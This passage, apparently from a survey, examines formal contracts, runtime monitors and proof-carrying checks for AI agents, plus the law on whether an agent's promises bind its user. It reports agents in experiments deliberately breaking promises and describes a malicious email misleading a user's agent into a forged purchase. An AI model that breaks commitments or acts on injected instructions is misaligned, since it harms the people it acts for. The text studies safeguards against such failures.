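The researchers replayed recordings through MonPoly, a monitoring program, without running any agents. The rules triggered alarms in 347 of 483 recorded attacks (71.8 per cent) in one collection and in 70.1 per cent of 1,931 successful attacks in another, but also in 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3 per cent). Two other monitoring programs found the same 347 cases in the first collection, so a fault in MonPoly is unlikely to explain that result.

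The false alarms came mostly from gaps in the recordings. In the collection with the ordinary runs, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again. Nobody can approve anything later, so a rule that allows payment only after approval forbids every payment. In banking tasks, where payments are routine, the rules raised alarms in 79.2 per cent of ordinary runs.

The payment rule did better when it raised an alarm only for recipients who had not appeared in earlier account records. In banking, false alarms from that rule fell from 44 to 24 per cent, while detection fell from 79.2 to 70 per cent. These percentages rest on only 25 ordinary runs, but the pattern also held across 700 runs from many models. The narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and could not add any, since it applies to fewer payments.

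Approvals are common when users have a chance to give them during the conversation. In a separate set of 1,980 customer-service recordings, 52.5 per cent contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything. None of the attack collections had real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues tested time limits on short logs they wrote. MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and reported a violation when the same export came after 48 hours. This shows that the language can express such a limit, but it doesn't show how often agents would exceed it.

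This study and the ContrAgent researchers both used R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records. The five general rules caught 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records, while ContrAgent caught 87 per cent. The comparison favours ContrAgent because its contracts came from R-Judge's own list of risks. Still, a firm checking whether its agent keeps a contract probably needs rules written for that contract and a log that records approvals and times.

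The five rules that the study calls obligations are all bans with an exception for approved actions, so an agent that did nothing would satisfy all of them.

### A proof before every call

A monitor has to decide whether to allow a call, so its rules must be simple enough for a program to decide quickly. Ciliberto and colleagues make the agent do more of this work. Under a proof-carrying contract, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that a call respects the contract before the call can run. Checking such a proof is usually far easier than finding it. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and carries out the call.

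In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Nobody except the consulate has received the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

Before signing, both sides agree on a model and a prompt for rating hotels. The Airlock records each rating, so asking again with the same evidence gives the same answer. It also holds the passport and an escrow of 300 euros, separate from the travel budget. The goal is a granted visa and a confirmed hotel booking for each night. Once the agent proves that it has met the goal, the Airlock pays the 300 euros to the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the escrow back.

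Suppose the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking complies with the third clause, and the booking call doesn't run. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5, which is too low. It finds another hotel with a rating of 8, proves that a 900-euro booking stays within the budget, and books it. If the agent claims its fee while the visa is still pending, the Airlock rejects the claim. The Airlock can do all this without detecting the agency's conflict of interest.

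Let C(s) mean that a state s satisfies all the clauses. The agent sees only part of the state, so its proof must cover every active state s that satisfies C and matches what it can see. For each of these states, it must show two things:

- The description of the tool allows the call from s, so at least one state could follow.
- C(s′) holds for every state s′ that the call could pass through or end in.

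The call needs the first condition because a statement about "every following state" is trivially true if no state follows. The second condition requires certainty. Suppose the agent has committed 1,700 euros and is trying to book a room for 280, but the booking tool might add a fee of up to 30. The total could reach 2,010 euros, so the agent can't prove that the booking is safe, however unlikely the fee. The travel contract avoids this problem because the amount given for a booking caps all charges.

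Prices and messages may change while the agent writes its proof, so the proof must also cover the changes that could occur during a set number of the Airlock's control steps. If the agent takes longer than that, it has to start again.

The compliance theorem states that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. It depends on four assumptions:

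- The checker accepts only correct proofs.
- The tool descriptions cover everything that can happen during a call, including changes from outside.
- The Airlock's control routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls.
- The Airlock runs as specified and carries out a call only if it has accepted a valid proof for it.

The proof goes step by step. The contract starts in a compliant state, and each later operation is either a control step, which preserves compliance by assumption, or a call whose accepted proof covers every state the call can reach. The contract is therefore in a compliant state before, during and after each operation.

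The completion theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, a contract of this standard form can end in at most one of three ways. It may be void because the starting conditions did not hold, settled from a state in which the agent had met the goal, or terminated because the Airlock found a condition for termination. Once a contract with a deadline has started, settlement or termination begins by that deadline.

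These theorems are about the Airlock's records. To apply them to the real trip, Ciliberto and colleagues also assume that the records describe the world correctly, that the clauses and goal capture what the parties want, and that the agent can act only through the Airlock. The travel contract shows how easily the clauses and goal can fail to capture what the parties want. Its formula for the goal requires some hotel for each night, so three hotels in three different cities would satisfy it and earn the agency its fee.

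The researchers have checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, but they have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time or what resources this takes. They also cover only one agent under one contract. The three-agent sale would need an extension, which they leave to a second paper.

### Can anything make an idle agent deliver?

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees rule out bad events but, apart from the deadline, don't ensure that good ones happen. An agent that does nothing keeps all three clauses of the travel contract, because it doesn't spend any money, send the passport to anyone or book a bad hotel. After 30 days, the Airlock refunds the escrow, but the family doesn't get a trip.

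A half-finished job could be worse for the family. Suppose the agent books two expensive nights that the family can't cancel, then stops. Every clause still holds, but the refund covers only the 300 euros in escrow, and the family may have spent most of its 2,000-euro budget on a trip it can't take.

A program can enforce a ban by refusing an action, and some programs can also enforce a duty by performing the required action themselves. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) describes an enforcer that can both suppress and cause actions in the system it supervises. A policy is enforceable if such an enforcer can always keep the system compliant, and transparently enforceable if it can do so while intervening only when a violation would otherwise occur. The Airlock's refund is a duty that a program performs itself, without the agent's help.

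In practice, therefore, enforcing a duty depends on whether the enforcer has the means to perform it. A payment system that holds the client's money can transfer it to the seller, so the bank's promise is enforceable. An enforcer that can only refuse calls can't do this. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), which studies enforcers of that sort, notes that any reasonably expressive logic has formulas that nobody can enforce. Shipping the lamp requires access to the warehouse. An enforcer could instruct an automated warehouse to send the parcel, but this would fail if the shop had already sold its last lamp to somebody else.

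Refusing actions can also cause a breach. AgenticRei denies every call when its engine has an internal error, which is sensible for preventing forbidden payments. But if the error happens on the last day for shipping, the denial makes the seller's agent miss its deadline.

An agent may also be idle because it doesn't know what to do after a refusal. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan before it calls any tools. A verifier checks that every path through the plan follows the rules, including rules that require a later action, and that the plan can't get stuck. A monitor still blocks forbidden calls, but the agent can then consult the plan for another way to proceed. On 207 tasks with four models, the system allowed no violations of the formal rules, and agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative.

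The plan helps an agent that is trying to finish the job, but it doesn't force an unwilling agent to carry out the next step. A plan may also end with a safe refusal rather than a completed task. Some agents in the contracting experiments broke promises on purpose, so a seller's agent needs a reason to deliver as well as a way to do so.

Escrow can provide one. Suppose the escrow pays the seller p on delivery, the seller has also put down a deposit d that it loses if it fails to deliver, and delivery costs it c. The cost includes whatever it could earn by selling the item to somebody else. Delivering leaves the seller with p − c, while not delivering leaves it with −d. Delivery is at least as good when

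p + d ≥ c.

If the lamp sells for 40 euros but another buyer now offers 50, escrow alone isn't enough to make the seller keep its promise, because it would earn 10 euros more by breaking it. If the seller would also forfeit a 15-euro deposit, breaking the promise would leave it 5 euros worse off. The travel contract requires no deposit from the agency, so a purely profit-seeking agent would stop whenever finishing the work cost more than the 300-euro fee.

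In the procurement contract that Azzopardi and colleagues use as their example, the buyer places the price of the minimum order in escrow, and the seller adds a performance guarantee. When the contract ends, the buyer may claim the guarantee if any order is undelivered or if more than a quarter of the orders were late. Once the seller has passed that limit, the guarantee gives it no reason to hurry with the remaining orders.

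Escrow also needs reliable evidence of delivery. A blockchain program can read a payment from the blockchain, but somebody has to report the delivery of a parcel. The seller's word isn't enough, and a client who has to confirm receipt could keep the lamp and refuse to confirm. Even a courier's scan shows only that a parcel arrived, not that it contained an unbroken lamp.

Escrow and deposits cover losses only up to the amount the parties set aside. If a missing lamp ruins a photo shoot worth 5,000 euros, a 15-euro deposit covers little of the loss, and the client has to seek compensation from the shop. For small purchases, a quick refund is probably worth more to the client than a legal claim.

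### What happens to "must" and "may"

These systems use very different amounts of the deontic vocabulary:

| System | Duties | Bans | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRei | Attached to permitted actions, with deadlines and waivers | Explicit, with priority rules | Explicit, but only in the sense that the engine lets the call run |
| ContrAgent | Formulas of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow" | Formulas that rule out an action | Any call that no formula rules out |
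| The five general rules | None | Risky actions without approval | Any other action |
| Proof-carrying contracts | A goal that releases the payment | Clauses that no state may violate | Any call that the agent can prove safe |

None of these permissions binds the other party as fully as a right to cancel does. The settlement rule in the travel contract comes closest. Once the agency's agent has proved the goal, the family can't veto the payment, so the agency has something like a right to be paid.

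Turning duties into conditions on states avoids Chisholm's problem, because the formulas contain no operator for "ought". It also means that a checker only has to test whether each possible state satisfies the clauses. But the conditions leave out the difference between keeping a promise and making up for breaking it. In CL, the seller's duty is O(ship) else O(refund), so a refund is due after a breach. The corresponding condition on states would be that by the deadline the seller has either shipped the lamp or refunded the money. Both outcomes satisfy it, so a seller's agent could accept an order, wait to see whether the price of lamps rises and refund the client if it does, without a violation.

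A drafter can restore some of the difference by recording late or missing shipments in the state and attaching a cost to them. Ciliberto and colleagues' language can express this because it allows the state to include past events, but the drafter has to build by hand what the "else" in CL provides.

Proof-carrying contracts aim to be impossible to violate, a property that CL's designers thought made a contract useless. For the passport this is clearly better, since no refund can undo its disclosure to a stranger. It suits the hotel budget less well. If the last available room would bring the total to 2,010 euros, a human travel agent might book it and offer to pay the extra 10 euros, and most families would be grateful. The Airlock would reject the booking, and the family might lose its trip.

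The conditions also differ from commitments in that they don't name a creditor who can release the agent from its duty. AgenticRei has waivers, but whoever writes the policy also writes the waivers, and that may be the shop. Under a proof-carrying contract, the client can release the seller only if the drafter provided for it in advance.

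## When does an agent's promise bind the party it acts for?

If a missing lamp costs the client more than the escrow covers, the client has to claim the rest from a person or company. The seller's agent can't pay, so the claim depends on whether the agent's promise bound the shop. Bartoletti and Zunino's example of a forged promise about a diamond shows how a contract logic can bind the wrong person even when every inference is valid.

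The seller in their example makes a standing offer, and a forger replies with a promise about Bob. Here pay(item, customer, address) means that the customer pays for the item to go to that address:

- Seller: for every item, customer and address, pay(item, customer, address) ↠ ship(item, address)
- Forger: ship(diamond, forger's address) ↠ pay(diamond, Bob, forger's address)

Let *pay* and *ship* stand for the payment and shipment in the forger's clause. The proof resembles the one for the circular sale:

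1. pay ↠ ship, from the seller's offer with the diamond, Bob and the forger's address filled in.
2. pay → ship, because a contractual implication always yields the ordinary one.
3. pay ↠ pay, from the forger's clause. Step 2 and PrePost let us replace its condition, ship, with pay.
4. pay, by Fix.
5. ship, from steps 4 and 2.

Bob now has to pay for a diamond that will go to the forger, although he never promised anything. Because the logic doesn't name who issues a clause, anyone who issues one counts as entitled to promise the action in it.

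With the "says" operator, which labels each promise with its issuer, the same clauses give a different result:

forger says pay(diamond, Bob, forger's address)

The name before "says" differs from the payer's name, and a program can reject any promise with such a mismatch. In the honest version of the example, Bob orders a drill, which produces "Bob says pay(drill, Bob, Bob's address)", where the names match.

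The label clears Bob, but it doesn't protect the seller. The seller's offer accepts a promise of payment from anybody, so the logic can still derive that the seller must ship the diamond. The seller could avoid this by accepting only the customer's own promise:

(customer says pay(item, customer, address)) ↠ ship(item, address)

For the diamond, the condition becomes "Bob says pay(diamond, Bob, forger's address)". The forger can't meet it, so there is no duty to ship. This works only if nobody but Bob can put "Bob says" in front of a clause. Bartoletti and Zunino therefore want participants to exchange digitally signed promises, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

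### A promise from Bob's own agent

Suppose a malicious email misleads Bob's own AI agent into making the promise about the diamond. If the agent signs with Bob's key, the label is "Bob", the names match and Bob owes the money. If it signs with its own key, the label is "Bob's agent" and the names don't match. But they don't match for the drill either, which Bob did want. The operator records who made a promise, but whether Bob is bound depends on whether the agent had his authority to make it.

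*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that AI agents often impersonate their users on websites, so the services can't tell whether the user or the agent is acting. It recommends credentials that name both the user who delegated authority and the agent that received it.

Once both names are available, a logic can include a rule for when the agent's promise counts as Bob's. The simplest is (agent says p) → (Bob says p). Researchers on access control would say that the agent "speaks for" Bob. This rule covers the drill, but it also covers the diamond and anything else that a malicious email could get the agent to promise. A safer rule adds a condition, where t is the time of the promise:

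(agent says p) ∧ authorised(Bob, agent, p, t) → (Bob says p)

The condition should hold only if there is a grant of authority that names the agent and passes five tests:

- **Principal:** Bob signed the grant, or somebody entitled to act for him did.
- **Scope:** The grant covers actions like p, such as buying tools.
- **Limit:** The amount in p, added to everything the agent has already committed, stays within the limit.
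- **Expiry:** The grant has not run out at time t.
- **Revocation:** Bob has not withdrawn the grant by time t.

The revocation test involves a negation, which can make the clauses inconsistent. It is therefore safer for a separate program to check the grant and pass only a positive result to the logic.

### An agent that promises more than its budget

Suppose the client in the running example gives its agent 100 euros to buy furniture by Friday. The agent promises 40 euros for the lamp on Tuesday and 70 for a desk on Wednesday. Each price is under 100, but together they come to 110. The rule turns the promise for the lamp into the client's promise, while the promise for the desk remains "agent says pay 70". The client therefore owes nothing for the desk, and a desk seller that accepts only the client's own promise owes nothing in return.

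The desk seller can't add up the client's spending unless it knows about the lamp. Even a shared record of spending may fail if the agent makes both promises at the same moment, because each seller would see that the client had spent nothing. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that deals with this. Before an agent commits to a transaction, the protocol checks the limit per transaction and the overall limit, and reserves the amount in a single step. It then issues a credential that the agent can use only once.

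Conditional promises are harder to count against a budget. Suppose the agent asks three shops for the same lamp and promises each of them 40 euros if it ships. If the promises count against the budget immediately, the agent can make only two of these offers, even though it needs only one lamp. If they count only once a shop accepts, all three shops may accept, and the client owes 120 euros. The agent could declare the three purchases mutually exclusive, but this makes the search for an agreement harder.

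A grant of authority also covers bad purchases within its limits. If an agent authorized to spend 100 euros on furniture agrees to pay 95 for a lamp worth 40, the client has still promised to pay.

### Delegation credentials

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose recording such grants with the login systems that websites already use. One digital token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, the delegation token, refers to both, sets out what the agent may do, and carries the user's signature. A shop that receives the delegation token can check who delegated authority, to which agent and for what.

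An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't give the shop this information. In one of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to do whatever a doctor can. The agent can't process video, so it makes a diagnosis without a specialist's recorded assessment, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning. If the agent's credentials had listed its limitations, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

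Like any other clause, the limits on an agent's authority have to be translated from plain language into formal rules. South and colleagues think plain-language limits are too ambiguous to be the only safeguard, since people may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". They suggest having a language model translate the user's wishes into structured rules for the user to review. They also prefer limits on resources, such as accounts and folders, to limits on tasks, because an ordinary program can enforce resource limits even if somebody tricks the agent. For a shopping agent, this favours "may charge this card up to 100 euros" over "may buy sensible furniture".

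A valid signature doesn't prove authority, because the forger could sign a credential stating that Bob had authorised the purchase. Joshi and colleagues therefore let each policy in AgenticRei name the issuers whose credentials count for a given action. They also describe how an agent's authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Financial firms introduce an agent to support human decisions, then gradually relax the requirement for confirmation until nobody can say who authorised what it does. An expiry date helps because somebody has to renew the grant for the agent to keep its authority.

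Revocation is more complicated when an agent has authority from several people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reports one scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If two flatmates share a shopping agent and one withdraws, the agent can keep buying for the other.

### Signed mandates in agent payments

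Payment companies have started to build similar records into purchases. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. Version 0.2, which the company Eco dates to April 2026, added support for payments that agents make while the user is absent. Google released this version as it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The August 2026 version of UCP, a protocol for the wider exchange between agents and shops, has an extension for AP2's mandates.

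AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds of signed record. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment what it may spend. Each can be "open", which means that it sets constraints for a future purchase, or "closed", which means that it approves one particular purchase. If the client is absent, the lamp sale goes as follows:

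1. The client's agent drafts the constraints. A screen that runs without a language model shows them to the client, who signs the open mandates. These contain the agent's public key, which others use to check its signature.
2. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the details of the lamp.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for the purchase. A hash, a short code computed from the checkout, ties them to that exact document.
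4. The shop checks that the lamp meets the client's constraints, and the company that provides the payment credential checks the payment.
5. The shop and the payment processor issue receipts.

AP2 requires ordinary program code to perform these checks, since it treats any agent run by a language model as a potential attacker. The two systems cover the parts of a grant as follows:

| Part of the grant | Delegation token | AP2's open mandates |
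|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user's signature and identity token | The user's signature, or the backing of a trusted agent provider |
| Agent | The agent's identity token | The agent's public key |
| Scope | Optional limits on tasks and resources | Constraints on the purchase |
| Limit | Spending limits that the service storing the card enforces | A budget and the permitted means of payment |
| Expiry | An expiry time | An expiry time, preferably as short as the task allows |
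| Revocation | An address where services can check for it | No rule in the main specification |

The limit relies on the agent obeying a rule, even though AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. To keep it from approving several purchases with the same mandate, the agent must not present a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. A misled agent could still show the same 100-euro mandate to the lamp seller and the desk seller, and each purchase would fit the constraints. A payment company that handled both could notice the overlap, but neither shop could. *Provable Authority* cites researchers who have added a single-use check to AP2 for problems of this kind.

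AP2 also lets a shop rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's signature. In the logic, the shop then has "provider says (client authorises the agent)", and it has to decide whether to treat that as equivalent to a statement from the client.

AP2's records cover only what the parties put into them. If the seller's agent writes in a chat that the lamp will arrive by Thursday, but the signed checkout has no delivery date, AP2 preserves evidence of the price but not of the promised date. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others. Its overview lists the user, the agent's developer, the shop and the card issuer among those who might be accountable for a wrong purchase, but does not specify who is.

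Card companies don't yet routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for shops, banks and card networks to see it.

### What the law makes of an agent's promise

The law does not require a human to approve each contract. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has enacted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, takes the same position, but a model law has no force until a country enacts it. The overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026)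 issued in September doesn't show whether any country has enacted this one, because it has no column for it.

Article 7 of the Model Law determines to whom an agent's action is attributed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result does not by itself change the attribution. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the text explains that the person who uses the system is the one with the strongest link to the action. To identify that person, judges may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The guide describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own.

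So the law and the formal rule can give different results for the desk. Under the formal rule, the client has not promised the 70 euros, because the agent had no authority to spend them. Under article 7, the agent's promise is the client's action, because the client was using the agent to buy furniture. Other rules of contract law decide whether the client is liable, but the client can't avoid liability merely by pointing out that a program made the promise.

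Under article 8, which is optional, the seller can't rely on an agent's action if the client could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the client did not expect it. If the seller saw a limit of 60 euros and accepted a promise of 70, it probably should have known. If the limit was secret, the client will find it hard to show that the seller knew or should have known. The client may also struggle to show that it could not reasonably have expected the action, since anyone who has used AI agents might reasonably expect them to exceed a budget sometimes.

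This gives the client a reason to reveal its budget, although doing so weakens its position in bargaining over the price. AP2 avoids part of this problem by putting the budget in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies and not to the shop. These companies can refuse the payment, but a refusal doesn't establish that there was no contract, so the shop might still claim the price.

### Whose knowledge counts?

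Some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew, and a program has no knowledge in the legal sense. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in 2017, B2C2's trading program sold ether there at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it.

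The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. It found that he had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

The majority's approach suits a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, as B2C2's did. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the model's developers never decided what it would offer for a lamp, and the client who wrote the instructions may not have known what it would offer. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a person's state of mind from the design of the system and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation, but left the matter to judges.

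Suppose the client's agent offers 4,000 euros for the 40-euro lamp, and the seller's agent notes in its log that this looks like a typing error but accepts anyway. Nobody at the shop has read the log. On the majority's approach, the shop may not have known about the error. Under article 8, a court could ask whether a reasonable seller would have known, which is easy to answer when the price is 100 times too high.

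### Who has to pay?

A company can also be liable for what its agent tells a customer, even without a contract on those terms. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although the policy published elsewhere on its website did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, so it compensated him for careless information and did not hold that the chatbot had made a binding promise. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a shop whose agent misstates a delivery date should expect customers to make a similar argument.

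For the sale, the formal rule and the Model Law compare as follows:

| What happened | Formal rule | Likely result under the Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| A forger used an agent to make a promise about the client | The client has promised nothing | The action belongs to the forger |
| The client's agent kept within its authority | The client has promised | The action belongs to the client |
| The agent exceeded a limit the seller couldn't see | The client has promised nothing | The action belongs to the client, who will probably have to pay |
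| The agent exceeded a limit the seller saw | The client has promised nothing | The action belongs to the client, but the seller may be unable to rely on it where article 8 applies |

The parties can reduce these differences by agreement. Article 7 gives priority to a procedure they have agreed on, and the guide accepts the rules of a platform that both sides have joined. A marketplace could therefore adopt a rule that a promise counts as the client's only if it comes with a valid mandate. Strangers who make a single purchase outside such a marketplace will rarely have agreed on a procedure.

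The Model Law doesn't regulate the relationship between a user and the company that supplies the system, and it leaves intact any claim the user may have against that company. If a software fault makes the client's agent buy two desks, the client may have to pay the shop first and then try to recover the money from the provider, under whatever terms the client accepted when signing up. UNCITRAL considered making the operator of a system responsible for its compliance with the law, but chose instead to prevent parties from using automation as an excuse, including for not performing a contract.

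Joshi and colleagues report that in April 2026 US banking regulators excluded AI agents from their new guidance on managing model risk, but affirmed that each bank remains responsible for governing them.

Under these rules, the agent itself has no legal duty. It has no property from which to pay damages, and the client can't sue it. Ciliberto and colleagues add that giving an agent legal obligations would not by itself give it a reason to care about breaking them. A formula such as O(seller's agent, ship) therefore specifies how the agent should behave. The shop's legal duty to ship is a separate formula, O(shop, ship).

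A trace can satisfy either formula without satisfying the other. If the agent calls the shipping tool correctly and the warehouse loses the lamp, the agent has met its specification, but the shop is in breach. If the agent never calls the tool, but an employee notices and sends the lamp on time, the agent has failed its specification, but the client has no claim. A monitor that watches only the agent's tool calls would misjudge whether the shop is in breach in both cases.

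## What happens when the participants change during the contract?

The formulas don't include the employee who rescued that last sale. Most shops also leave delivery to a courier, so even a simple sale soon involves someone who wasn't present when the agents made their promises.

The event-based model cannot represent a participant who joins after the contract begins. Its set of participants is finite and each event belongs to one of them, so *ship* belongs to the seller's agent throughout the contract. A later version of the theory by Bartoletti and colleagues allows unlimited events, but each event still belongs to a single participant. The deontic logics of Kharraz and colleagues and of Pace and Schapachnik each describe exactly two parties.

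AI agents strain this assumption more than shops do, because software is easy to copy, stop and replace:

- The seller's agent may hand part of the job to a sub-agent, or to an outside agent such as a courier's.
- The shop may run several copies of its agent at once.
- The agent may stop existing after one task, which Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe as typical of agents built on language models.
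- The shop may replace the model behind its agent after the agent has made a promise but before it has kept it.

### Offers to unknown participants

The seller's standing offer in the diamond example began "for every item, customer and address". Propositional Contract Logic can't express "for every", so a drafter has to write a separate clause for each combination. A shop with 10 items, 1,000 customers and 1,000 addresses needs 10 million clauses, and one new customer at a new address adds about 20,000. The clauses can't cover a customer whose name the shop doesn't know.

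Bartoletti and Zunino considered adding quantifiers, the symbols for "for every" and "there is", so that many parties could match one offer. They accepted that this would make the logic undecidable. The search for a proof currently ends because a formula has finitely many parts. With quantifiers, a formula that begins "for every customer" has a separate instance for each name, and a proof may need names introduced during the search. A program that tries the instances one after another will find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever. No program could always tell whether a proof exists, because the extended logic would include first-order intuitionistic logic, which is undecidable.

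Bartoletti and Zunino expected to find decidable fragments that still cover useful contracts. An obvious way to get such a fragment is to let "every customer" range over a finite list. The program can then write out all the instances, but somebody has to extend the list and rerun the program whenever a customer who isn't on it arrives.

### A courier that fails

Suppose the client's agent has clicked and the bank's agent has paid. The seller's agent engages a courier's agent and hands over the lamp, which then sits in the courier's depot. Who is culpable in the event-based model depends on how the drafter records the courier:

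| Clauses about shipping | Culpable after the courier fails |
|---|---|
| pay ⊢ ship, and *ship* belongs to the seller's agent | The seller's agent |
| pay ⊢ ship, and *ship* now belongs to the courier's agent | The courier's agent |
| The first version, plus pay ⊢ handover and handover ⊢ carry | Both |
| pay ⊢ handover, handover ⊢ carry and carry ⊢ ship | The courier's agent |

In the last two versions, *handover* and *ship* belong to the seller's agent and *carry* to the courier's.

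The first version protects the client but leaves out the courier's fault. The second lets a seller escape its duty by editing one line, and leaves the client with a claim against a company it never chose. The fourth has the same effect because it makes *ship* wait for *carry*, so the seller promises to ship only if the courier does its job. This ordering looks harmless because a lamp can't arrive before somebody carries it.

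The third version gives the answer most people would expect, but it fits poorly with Bartoletti and colleagues' assumption that a culpable participant can always clear itself. The seller's agent can't do so while the lamp is in someone else's depot.

A two-party logic can handle the courier if the drafter splits the sale into two contracts. In the contract between client and seller, anything the courier attempts counts as the seller's attempt. In the contract between seller and courier, a refusal by the client counts as the seller's refusal. If the courier never turns up, the seller is to blame in the first contract and the courier in the second. If the client refuses the parcel, the client is to blame in the first and the seller in the second, so the seller may have to pay the courier and recover the money from the client. The results are sensible, but the drafter has to write these attribution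 rules by hand.

### Delegating and assigning a promise

The event-based model also leaves out to whom each participant owes its duty. Singh's commitments include this, and his theory has operations for changing it. The seller's promise is again C(seller, client, pay, ship). The two operations and ordinary subcontracting have different results:

- **Delegation** changes the debtor. The courier now owes the shipment to the client: C(courier, client, pay, ship). In Singh's version the seller remains ultimately responsible.
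- **Assignment** changes the creditor. If the client gives the purchase to a friend, the seller owes the friend: C(seller, friend, pay, ship).
- **Subcontracting** leaves the original promise alone and adds another, C(courier, seller, fee, carry).

The client can demand the lamp directly from the courier after a delegation but not after subcontracting, because a subcontracted courier owes its work only to the seller. The type of change also affects who can cancel the delivery. A subcontracted courier that accepts a cancellation from the client breaks its promise to the seller. After an assignment, the original client can no longer release the seller, because the friend is now the creditor.

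### Rights, liability and performance in Symboleo

Symboleo contracts are written between roles, such as buyer and seller, and each role is bound to a party when the contract runs (Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues, *Specification and Analysis of Legal Contracts with Symboleo*). Contracts, obligations and powers each have a life cycle. An obligation comes into existence when its trigger occurs, may be in effect or suspended, and ends in a state such as fulfilment, violation or termination. Some obligations outlive the contract, such as a duty to keep its terms secret for six months after it ends.

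Powers can add new duties while a contract is running. In a contract for supplying electricity to a Californian grid operator, if the supplier fails to deliver, the operator gains the power to impose a penalty of half the bid price. If the operator uses that power, the supplier has a new obligation to pay.

For each obligation and power, Symboleo records who holds the right, who is liable and who performs. When an obligation starts, the creditor holds the right and the debtor is both liable and the performer. The language can then share or transfer each of the three separately. Parvizimosaed and colleagues use these steps to define three legal operations, with the following effects on the duty to ship:

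| What the seller does | Who is liable | Who performs | Who answers for a missing lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the job | Seller | Seller | Seller |
| Subcontracts the shipping | Seller | Seller and courier | Seller to the client, courier to the seller |
| Assigns its right to the money to the courier | Seller | Seller | Seller |
| Substitutes the courier for itself, with everyone's consent | Courier | Courier | Courier |

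A subcontractor's failure doesn't by itself violate the original obligation. If a courier fails, the seller is still a performer, so it can hire another one before the deadline. The team left out delegation and novation, another way of replacing a party, because legal systems interpret these terms differently.

Substitution transfers only active obligations and powers, which creates a risk for the party that steps in. If the bank has already paid the seller, no right to payment is left to transfer, so the courier takes on the duty to ship without receiving the price. The courier's agent should demand the money before consenting to the substitution. The same rule protects the courier from liability for duties the seller has already violated, because those are no longer active and stay with the seller.

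Symboleo has two analysis tools. SymboleoCC takes a contract and a sequence of events and works out the resulting state of every obligation. In a contract for Argentine meat, for example, a user can enter a delivery without a payment and check that the tool marks the delivery as fulfilled and the payment as violated. SymboleoPC translates a contract for a model checker, which tests every possible behaviour against a property such as "the contract always ends within 20 days" and returns a counterexample if the property fails.

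In *Symboleo*, Parvizimosaed (2022) tested how SymboleoPC scales by varying the number of obligations and powers and the dependencies between them, and timing both the search for all reachable states and the checking of properties. The thesis describes the results as positive. But replacing participants could make the search much larger. If any of 20 couriers may take over any of five deliveries, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to assign the deliveries. A model checker can often treat many such cases together, but it still needs a finite list of candidates in advance.

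Symboleo defines a party as a person or institution that owns assets, so the seller in the table is the shop, not its agent. A drafter has to add another layer to record which agent does the shipping.

### A new session for each agreement

CO2 does not need a list of participants. It is a calculus, a small formal programming language, that Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino (2012), in *Contract-Oriented Computing in CO2*, designed for programs that find partners while they run. It works with several contract languages, including Propositional Contract Logic. An agreement comes about as follows:

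1. Participants advertise their contracts to a broker. They owe nothing yet.
2. The broker looks for contracts that together guarantee some result, such as "the seller ships".
3. If it finds them, it opens a session with a fresh name and moves the contracts into it.
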